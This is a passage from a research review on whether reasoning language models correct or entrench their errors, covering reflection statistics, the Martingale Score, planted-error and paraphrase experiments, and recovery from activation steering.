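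In this study, a reflection is everything between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirming if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and correcting if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirming, and in most cases fewer than 2% were correcting. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

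The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. Suppose 100 transcripts contain four reflections each, and 80 of the transcripts begin with a right answer. If the model fixes 3 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils none of the 80 right ones, only 3 of its 400 reflections (0.75%) correct an error, even though its recovery rate is 15%. The models also reflected more on easier problems, which further lowers the share of reflections that correct an error.

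Dividing each model's gain in accuracy by its share of wrong first answers gives a minimum for its recovery rate. On the average of the five benchmarks, this minimum runs from 7% for two small models to 19% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The actual rates are higher if the models also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

The same calculation gives 29% to 67% on MATH-500, but no more than 9% for any model on AIME 2024, where one model lost accuracy. Wrong answers to these harder problems mostly stayed wrong. The MATH-500 figures are probably too high. Only 5% to 16% of first answers there were wrong, so the figures would be inflated if the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer in even a few percent of transcripts. Each of those would look like an error that the model later fixed.

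Three studies from 2026 counted changes in both directions:

- *REIN* (2026) compares draft and final answers in a system that can also decline to answer.
- *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) examines an audio model's answers before and after phrases such as "Let me listen again".
- *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a cue to reconsider and generates a second response. Spontaneous changes of direction were rare in its transcripts.

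The table shows why the choice of denominator matters. The rates for *The Illusion of Insight* are calculated from its published counts and accuracies on mathematics.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Corrections as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REIN* | 11.0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| *Long Listening Thoughts* | 24.3% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| *The Illusion of Insight* | about 23% | about 23% | about 16% |

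In *The Illusion of Insight*, the model lost right answers at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, but accuracy still rose from 32.2% to 40.6% because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. By the break-even rule, the same rates would lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 50%. *REIN* has the lowest recovery rate of the three, but so few right answers become wrong that revision would still help a model that started at 90% accuracy.

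Kang and colleagues' study shows that reflection adds little after the first answer appears, but their method doesn't measure self-correction before that answer. If a model notices a sign error halfway through a derivation and fixes it, the result counts as a good first try.

### When the answer settles

Researchers can study that earlier stage by forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped Qwen3 models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They also recorded the answer each model gave with no reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

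Part of this stability comes from the tasks, since some queries only required choosing a software tool, and those answers almost never changed. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer flipped about three times per transcript and soon flipped back. An attractor would produce these returns, but so would noise around two options with nearly equal scores.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer in a sharp transition, often a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at the transition shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

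These results describe models settling on an answer early, which is different from becoming more entrenched in it. The answer's probability didn't keep rising, as it should have if later reasoning kept strengthening the answer. However, a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise, and it doesn't measure how hard it would be to change the answer.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but the wrong option took the lead within the first quarter of the reasoning and kept it. On these questions, the early reasoning introduced the error and the later reasoning did not remove it. The sample contained only questions that the model finally got wrong, so it excluded every successful correction.

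A model could also lose a right answer by continuing to reason. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) took 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model held the right answer and ran four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

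Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy among unfinished transcripts can fall as token counts rise, even when no answer gets worse. Easy problems finish early, so the transcripts still running at a high token count come disproportionately from hard problems. When the researchers followed the same transcripts from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of these transcripts had probably not finished a first derivation, so reflection can't account for the whole gain.

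### What models learn from reflective transcripts

Training on transcripts full of reflection improves models, even if reflection rarely changes an answer. To study why, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on six datasets of transcripts, cut at the first candidate answer in one dataset, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset contained 28 million tokens, so those with longer transcripts covered fewer problems.

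Training on transcripts from Qwen3-8B with six candidate answers instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.05 points. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and 0.3 from reflection. With transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, reflection contributed 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained.

The models had little chance to learn correction from the training data, because every transcript ended correctly and gave the right answer more than six times. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment using about 6,000 problems, each with one transcript that corrected an error and another that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of correcting transcripts from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend.

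Those figures are recovery rates for a single reflection, and a transcript usually contains several. If each reflection corrected 5% of the remaining wrong answers, five reflections would correct 23% of them in total. However, examples of correction did not make the models better at correcting their errors.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective transcripts improve a model's first attempt by showing it several ways to solve each problem. The model might instead learn to check its work before answering, but the number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same, which is some evidence against that explanation.

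The pattern was similar in two models compared before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Errors that branch

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that later solutions in a transcript often do harm. They separate the first solution from the alternatives that follow and map the errors in each. A language model lists the errors in order and rates, from 1 to 5, how likely each error is to have caused each later one. The nearest earlier error with a score of at least 4 becomes the later error's parent. An error without a parent starts a new tree.

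On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 error trees with 7.1 errors each, while later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Correcting an error near the end of a branch seldom stopped the tree from growing, because in 84% of cases the earlier error behind it, still uncorrected, soon led to another. When the researchers instead corrected the error at the root, the tree ended up with 42% as many errors as an uncorrected copy.

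A mistake could plausibly persist because the faulty step stays in the transcript, and the model keeps building on it even after fixing one of its consequences. The error counts are harder to interpret. Multiplying the averages gives about 22 errors per first solution on MATH-500, yet Qwen3-8B solves 95.9% of those problems. Either most of the errors are harmless or repaired, or the annotating model marks too many.

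Jiang and colleagues report that later solutions turn a right first solution into a wrong answer in up to 21.2% of cases. That percentage excludes cases in which the first and later solutions were both right, so it overstates the risk to a right answer. Their figures imply that later solutions correct 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME rates agree well with Kang and colleagues' data, which give minimum rates of 2% to 10% on the same benchmark.

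The two studies differ on how many right answers the models lose. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues' figures together imply that accuracy fell from about 65% after the first solution to 61% at the end, while Kang and colleagues found a rise from 67.9% to 70.8%. One possible cause is the 16,000-token limit in Jiang and colleagues' main experiments. Kang and colleagues' transcripts for this model and benchmark averaged about that length or more, so the limit would have cut off many of them. An unfinished transcript would probably count as wrong even if it already contained the right answer.

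The most direct evidence of entrenchment in *FoE* comes from telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error. The researchers did this at different points in the transcript, always about errors from its first fifth, and sorted the responses into three types:

| | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction: the model finds and fixes the error | 67.1% | about 5% |
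| Fake correction: it changes the wording but keeps the faulty logic | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal: it denies or ignores the error | 0.5% | 31.1% |

This decline could be due to entrenchment, as support for the error accumulates. But the model may also have already fixed the easier errors, leaving the harder ones, or it may struggle to locate a mistake thousands of tokens back. Comparing how often the model corrects the same early error in a short transcript and in a long one full of unrelated text would separate the effect of distance from that of accumulated support.

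The warning is also external feedback, so these percentages don't measure how often models correct errors when reflecting unaided. They show that an outside hint can fail when it arrives late, and that a revised sentence is poor evidence that the reasoning has changed.

Another experiment tested how stable correct answers were. Jiang and colleagues cut correct solutions partway through and generated 100 new endings from each cut. The new endings were wrong 0.7% of the time for first solutions and 18.2% for later ones. They conclude that later solutions follow riskier reasoning, but the problems may differ too, since the average for a fourth solution covers only problems on which the model wrote at least four. Even when only the first tenth of a first solution remained, fewer than 1% of endings were wrong, so the model could solve those problems almost from scratch.

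### The Martingale Score

Transcripts can also show gradual changes in belief on questions with no answer key. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures entrenchment with a principle from probability theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which always updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, can't predict the direction of its next change of mind. If it gives an event a 60% chance and expects further thought to raise that to 70% on average, it should already say 70%.

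Let *b* be the belief before a reasoning step and Δb the change during it. The principle, known as the martingale property, is

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

To test it, He and colleagues fit a straight line across many questions:

Δb = M·b + β₀ + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose four beliefs start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and change by −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03. Each increase of 0.2 in the starting belief adds 0.02 to the change, so M = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same slope and interprets a negative value as over-reaction.

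If the score M is positive and the same line applies at every step, beliefs move away from a balance point, and each step multiplies their distance from it by 1 + M. The midpoint between the two answers in the earlier worked example repels nearby states in the same way.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three domains:

- **Forecasting:** questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket.
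- **Disputed opinions:** posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, whose authors invite counterarguments.
- **Peer review:** whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt had positive scores. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for opinions. At these rates, the distance from the balance point would grow over ten steps by a factor of about 2.7 for opinions and 1.4 for forecasting. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference.

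In forecasting, setups with higher Martingale Scores tended to make less accurate predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than this baseline, and setups near 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across models and prompts, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. The researchers say they did not establish the same link for peer review.

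GPT-4o estimated the reasoning model's beliefs by reading each transcript and assigning a probability after every step, but it was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The score may therefore partly measure how one-sided text persuades a reader. Other models and two human evaluators gave similar ratings, but readers can agree with each other without recovering the reasoning model's own belief.

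### When a predictable change is right

A model that starts out underconfident should move predictably towards its first hunch. For example, it might initially give "yes" a 60% chance on some questions and move to 70% after reasoning, while moving from 40% to 30% on an equal number of others. The slope of the change in probability against the initial probability is then 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is a very high Martingale Score.

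Whether the change helps depends on how often the first hunch is right:

| Hunch is right | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The model's beliefs change identically in both rows, but accuracy improves in one and falls in the other. A positive score indicates that the earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

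Underconfidence is a realistic possibility because a model with limited computation can gain from further reasoning even without outside evidence. Zhou and colleagues make a related distinction between the chance that a model's current answer is right and the chance that its final answer will be right. The current answer's chance of being right can drift predictably, by the amount of accuracy that further reasoning gains or loses, while an exact forecast of the final answer's correctness has no predictable drift even if further reasoning is harmful.

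The objection is weaker for forecasting, where higher Martingale Scores accompanied worse predictions. But in one of He and colleagues' forecasting analyses, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so reasoning can be useful even when the score is positive. Opinion questions have no answer key against which to check this. For resolved questions, researchers could group beliefs by their starting level and compare how often the answer was "yes" with the beliefs before and after reasoning. A match with the later beliefs would mean the model was underconfident at first, while a match with the earlier ones would mean reasoning had entrenched its initial view.

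### Extended thinking and contrary evidence

DeepSeek-R1 was the least entrenched model that He and colleagues tested, but they did not study reasoning models systematically. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because one of the models it tests, Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without extended thinking.

*DERELAB* generates conversations about invented objects that follow general rules with exceptions. After each new fact, the model says whether a conclusion holds, fails or remains unknown. A program works out the correct answer from the rules, and the made-up names prevent the model from relying on memory.

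The researchers measured confirmation bias on turns where the model had just said that the conclusion held. The score was the model's accuracy when the new fact supported the conclusion minus its accuracy when the new fact defeated it. A model that always repeated "yes" would score 1.

| Model | Bias gap, rules with exceptions | Bias gap, inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without extended thinking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
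| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Extended thinking almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias on rules with exceptions, so longer reasoning doesn't always make a model defend its earlier answer. But GPT-5-mini kept a gap of 0.67 on the same task, even though it apparently noticed the contrary evidence. It correctly identified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time.

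The bias gap may also include ordinary reasoning failures. A model that has answered "yes" can keep that answer after a supporting fact, but it may have to follow a chain of exceptions to respond correctly to a defeating fact. Extended thinking could close the gap by improving that inference, without changing any preference for earlier answers. Each turn also supplies new information, so the result shows more about how a model responds to outside evidence than about how well it finds errors unaided.

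## Experiments that plant errors and watch for recovery

A transcript contains only the errors the model happened to make, and it doesn't show what the model would have answered without them. Researchers can avoid both problems by taking a run that leads to the right answer, planting an error in its text, and letting the model continue.

### What a return rate estimates

The return rate is the closest practical measure of basin stability, because it is the share of disturbed runs that still end in the right answer. It covers only the kinds of disturbance the experimenter chose, so a model that always recovers from a misplaced decimal point may not recover from a misread question.

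The marble analogy is imperfect because a push ends in a moment, while a planted error stays in the transcript and can affect every later token. A return rate needs a baseline, because some undisturbed runs go wrong too. If a model would finish correctly 80% of the time from the same point without the error, a return rate of 80% means the error did not lower the model's accuracy.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, show that the effect of a disturbance depends heavily on its kind. They gave 13 models, from a 3-billion-parameter one to GPT-5.2, the beginnings of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A false calculation such as "9 × 4 = 15" reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 10%, and padding the solution with irrelevant remarks lowered it by 6% at most.

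Padding hardly tests recovery, though, because it leaves the correct solution in place. In the paper's example, the padded text still contains the final answer. An average over all five kinds of disturbance would therefore depend mostly on how many demanding ones the experimenter included. The differences of a few points are also uncertain, since each kind had only 100 problems.

### Altered solution stubs

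In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this text, for example by swapping an operator or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model continued as if the altered text were its own. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without the alteration.

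| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

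Every model sometimes recovered, including those without special training in reasoning. But on GSM8K, the three smallest models reached the right answer about one time in nine, and only DeepSeek-R1 came close to its normal accuracy.

Some of the runs would have failed even without the alteration, so dividing each altered score by the unaltered one gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the return rate. On GSM8K this ratio is 11% to 13% for the three smallest models, about 44% for Llama and Qwen, and 93% for DeepSeek-R1. Every model has a higher ratio on MATH-500, even though the problems there are harder. This may be because 100 tokens cover less of a long solution, which leaves more room to notice a mistake.

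Silver and colleagues also had all seven models continue altered stubs written by a different model. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 87.0% on GSM8K, but QwQ fell to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts checking its work only when the preceding text resembles its own style. The experiment did not test unaltered versions of these stubs, so the unfamiliar style alone could have caused the drop.

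Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be easy to spot because they differ from the mistakes a model would make itself. They also couldn't guarantee that every commercial service they used treated the stub as the model's own words. If a service presented it as someone else's text, the model had an easier task, as later experiments show.

### Disturbing a reasoning model's own chain

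Reasoning models recovered far more often in a study by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their models had solved. They cut each model's chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and applied one of seven disturbances:

- **Harmless:** add a correct step written by another model, or paraphrase the whole chain so far.
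- **Irrelevant:** insert random characters into the last step, or replace it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading:** add a wrong step, insert an invented mathematical fact, or replace the last step with the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The model then wrote eight continuations. It counted as robust on that problem if at least five were right. Most models recovered from nearly every disturbance. Early disturbances did more harm, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with further reasoning between them.

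Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it left the content unchanged. The researchers link this loss to a drop in expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose immediately after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing reduced it to 6.8% in the rewritten text, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences.

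Von Recum and colleagues conclude from this that doubt is a central recovery mechanism. The evidence is suggestive at best, since doubt was only slightly more common in the runs that ended correctly. Paraphrasing also shortened several models' reasoning by about 60%, so they may have lost accuracy simply because they reasoned less.

Adding "Wait" after the disturbance tests the role of doubt more directly. On logic problems, it raised the share of robust cases by up to 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, but by less than one point after a wrong step. (The models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement.)

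Recovery sometimes made the chains much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step lengthened them by 58% on average, but most of that comes from one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew by 390%. The other eight averaged 16%. A correct step from another model lengthened those eight models' chains by about 6%, so the error itself accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of their growth. Phi's chains grew by 404% even after a correct step, so error correction can't explain their added length.

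The researchers also had some models continue each other's disturbed chains. Success depended almost entirely on which model finished the problem. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% to 99% of problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65% to 68%, regardless of which model had written the chain. The stronger model may have corrected the error, but it may also have been able to solve the problem whatever the chain contained.

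Models recover less reliably from larger disturbances. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took problems that 15 open-weight models solved in all eight attempts and inserted a fifth of each model's reasoning about a different problem. The average return rate fell to 74.9% on mathematics and 59.1% on coding. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics tests, returned only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B returned 98.4% of the time.

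These results differ from those of von Recum and colleagues, who found that larger models were generally more robust and that most models recovered from the inserted opening of an unrelated reasoning chain. The two studies used different models, but the amount of inserted text probably matters too, since a model can disregard one stray paragraph more easily than a fifth of a chain written in its own style.

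The inserted text did the most damage at the start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's original first paragraph, the average return rate rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from losing track of the question rather than from accepting a false step.

Small models trained on AM-Thinking's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on other teachers' solutions, even though their accuracy on ordinary problems was similar. Reinforcement learning then raised their return rates by 15 to 29 percentage points.

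### Bypass, correction and propagation

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) sorts the outcomes into three types. In silent bypass, the model carries on as if the error weren't there. In self-correction, it explicitly identifies the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step and gives a wrong answer.

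The researchers took correct solutions, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and removed everything after it. The tests were GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). A language model classified most of the continuations that their automatic rules couldn't classify.

| Model | Test | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
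|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

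Gemma's return rate on GSM8K was 96.1%, but it explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of cases. The return rate is a valid measure of stability, because the model still reached the right answer after the disturbance, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of correction. A return shows correction only if the model would have reached a different answer by relying on the altered text.

Bypass is also hard to distinguish from correction. When Jia and Mu reclassified the successful continuations with four different prompts, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators also interpreted many of the supposed self-corrections as bypasses. Even a clear bypass doesn't rule out that the model detected the error without mentioning it. The propagation rate didn't depend on these prompts, because it was based on whether the final answer was wrong.

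After Silver and colleagues altered its GSM8K stubs, Gemma 2 27B reached the right answer only 12.1% of the time, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B returned to the right answer 96.1% of the time in Jia and Mu's experiment. The gap is too large to be explained by Jia and Mu starting only from correct solutions. The alterations probably differed in how much they affected the rest of the calculation. A rule that changes one number may leave the model with everything it needs to recover, whereas a language model can generate a change that affects later steps.

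Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty matters much more than the type of disturbance. Altering numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of Gemma's continuations on GSM8K but 64.5% on a set of multistep arithmetic problems. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and type for 0.8%. On the multistep arithmetic problems, however, type made a large difference, since verbal disturbances led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

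Some of the wrong answers may not have come from the planted error. Gemma normally gets 25% of MMLU questions and 42% of BIG-Bench Hard questions wrong, which is close to its propagation rates. On hard questions, a disturbance might just cause the model to try again and fail at its usual rate. But the experiment used only questions that Gemma had already answered correctly, so fresh attempts should fail less often than usual. Gemma also tended to reuse words from the planted text when its answer was wrong. The disturbances probably caused some of the errors, but only fresh attempts at the same questions would show how many.

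### The self-correction blind spot

Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes that language models had made in competition mathematics.

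The self-correction blind spot is

B = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own reply, B is 1 − 20/60, or about 67%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors when a user seemed to have made them. (This is the pattern that the SPARC theory tries to explain.)

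Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large reasoning datasets contain 30 and 170. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning on. Most of these errors were therefore not in deep basins, since one added word was enough for the model to correct them.

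The original failure may have more to do with the model stopping than with it defending the error. In the 1 + 1 example, the model's reply already contains a complete answer, so the most natural next step is to end the reply. When a user makes the false statement, the natural next step is to respond to it. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from that of where it appears in the conversation.

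The benchmark also favored "Wait" because every item contained an error, so the word had no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the FlipFlop experiment, asking "Are you sure?" made models abandon many right answers. Testing whether "Wait" improves accuracy overall would require adding it after right answers as well.

Models' natural errors were much harder to correct. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each one as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this range as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The low rate suggests that tests with planted errors overstate how well models correct errors, since a natural error may come from a misconception that also affects the check.

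### Recovery from activation steering

Activation steering disturbs a model's hidden state without editing the text. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at every token, which pushes the output towards a particular topic or style. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability.

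The researchers counted an explicit recovery when a model announced a new start and its last attempt scored higher than its first. This happened in 3.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's 4,877 responses and in fewer than 1% for each of the four smaller models. Llama restarted in 7.4% of responses, and about half of those restarts led to an improvement. It never restarted without steering. The 3.8% figure leaves out responses that returned to the question without announcing it, so it is not a full return rate.

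The steering continues throughout the response, unlike a planted error. It therefore acts like the constant push h in the earlier worked example, and a model that recovers has to stay on topic against it.

To find out what drives recovery, the researchers identified 26 features (directions in the hidden state that often correspond to recognisable concepts) whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Explicit recovery fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, or about 50 fewer recoveries in nearly 4,900 responses. Disabling random features with similar activity did not cause a similar drop. The 26 features seem to contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

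The researchers tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself in order to restart. With steering turned off, they prefilled the model's reply with off-topic text from its own steered responses. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of these restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful recovery less likely.

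The researchers then asked why the model stays on topic after it restarts. One explanation is that it now has on-topic text to continue from. They compared relevance scores for three kinds of steered text, using 447 successful recoveries:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

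On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism might account for the rest. They also chose these recoveries because the later attempt had improved, and that selection could produce part of the gap.

All of these scores measure relevance to the question. A response that returned to probability but gave a false formula would still count as a return to the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether models return to correct answers.

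### The missing half: disturbing wrong runs

The planted-error experiments all start from runs that were going well, or from solutions known to be correct. A high return rate could mean that the model is drawn towards correct answers, but it could also mean that the model returns to whatever answer it usually gives. To tell these apart, researchers need to disturb wrong runs as well. If 90% of disturbed runs return to their original answer, whether it was right or wrong, the model is stable but doesn't favour correct answers.

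Li and Goyal ran a similar test on problems that a model had solved in at most one of eight attempts. They gave the model the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and let it continue. With this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested. Some models rejected a correct answer that the supplied text already contained. We would expect these results if the model's only attractor were a wrong answer, but the model may also lack the skill to finish the solution. The model also received the guidance before it had written anything, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is for a model to abandon an error it has already started making.

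*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports that when a small puzzle-solving network was rerun with random disturbances on a puzzle it had failed, 92% of the reruns stayed in the wrong basin.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used prompts that the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes completed correctly and sometimes falsely. Akarlar copied the hidden state at one layer and token from a wrong run into a right run, or the reverse, and let the model continue. At the most effective layers, the copied state turned right runs wrong in 87.5% of trials but wrong runs right in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that it is easy to push a model into a false answer and hard to get it back out.

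The baseline undermines this comparison. When Akarlar reran the prompts, only 10.4% of the completions were right. That is a fair baseline for rescuing wrong runs, but spoiling right runs should be compared with how often the model goes wrong anyway, which could be as high as 89.6%. None of the controls copied a state from one right run into another, so it might be that any disturbance would have spoiled the right runs by letting the model make its usual error.

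The samples were also small, with 24 trials per condition. Different parts of the paper give rescue rates of 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3% for the same intervention, at layer 20 and the first step after the prompt. Akarlar claims that rescue requires intervention over several steps, but the evidence is a rise from 12.5% to 33.3%, which is no larger than the variation among those reported rates.

Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a more systematic way to compare the two directions, the asymmetry coefficient

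A = R_out / R_in

R_in is the smallest steering push that moves a model into a given mode of behaviour, and R_out is the smallest push that moves it out. Kelly is writing about modes such as refusal and verbosity, but a wrong answer can also be treated as a mode. R_in is then the smallest push that makes a correct run go wrong, and R_out is the smallest push that corrects a wrong run. If A, the ratio of R_out to R_in, is above 1, errors are harder to leave than to enter.

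In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, setting h = 0 puts the boundary halfway between the two answers, so A = 1. With h = 0.2, a single push of 0.67 is enough to leave the wrong answer, but leaving the right one takes 1.30, so A is about 0.5. With h = −0.2, the two distances swap and A is about 1.9. The ratio A therefore measures the tilt between the answers, and it would be the same whether both basins were equally deep or equally shallow.

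This is a problem for the way Kelly wants to use it, which is to distinguish between four explanations of why a model stays in a mode:

| Explanation | Predicted A | How the model leaves as the push grows |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply depends on the text so far | About 1 | Gradually |
| Training reinforced some modes more than others | Above 1 for those modes only | Gradually, with more resistance |
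| Text already written reinforces the mode | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is an attractor | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | Suddenly, past a threshold |

In the example, both answers are attractors when h = 0, but A is exactly 1. With only two modes, leaving one means entering the other, so the two ratios are reciprocals and can't both be above 1. The last column is more useful, because a basin boundary would produce a sudden exit past a threshold.

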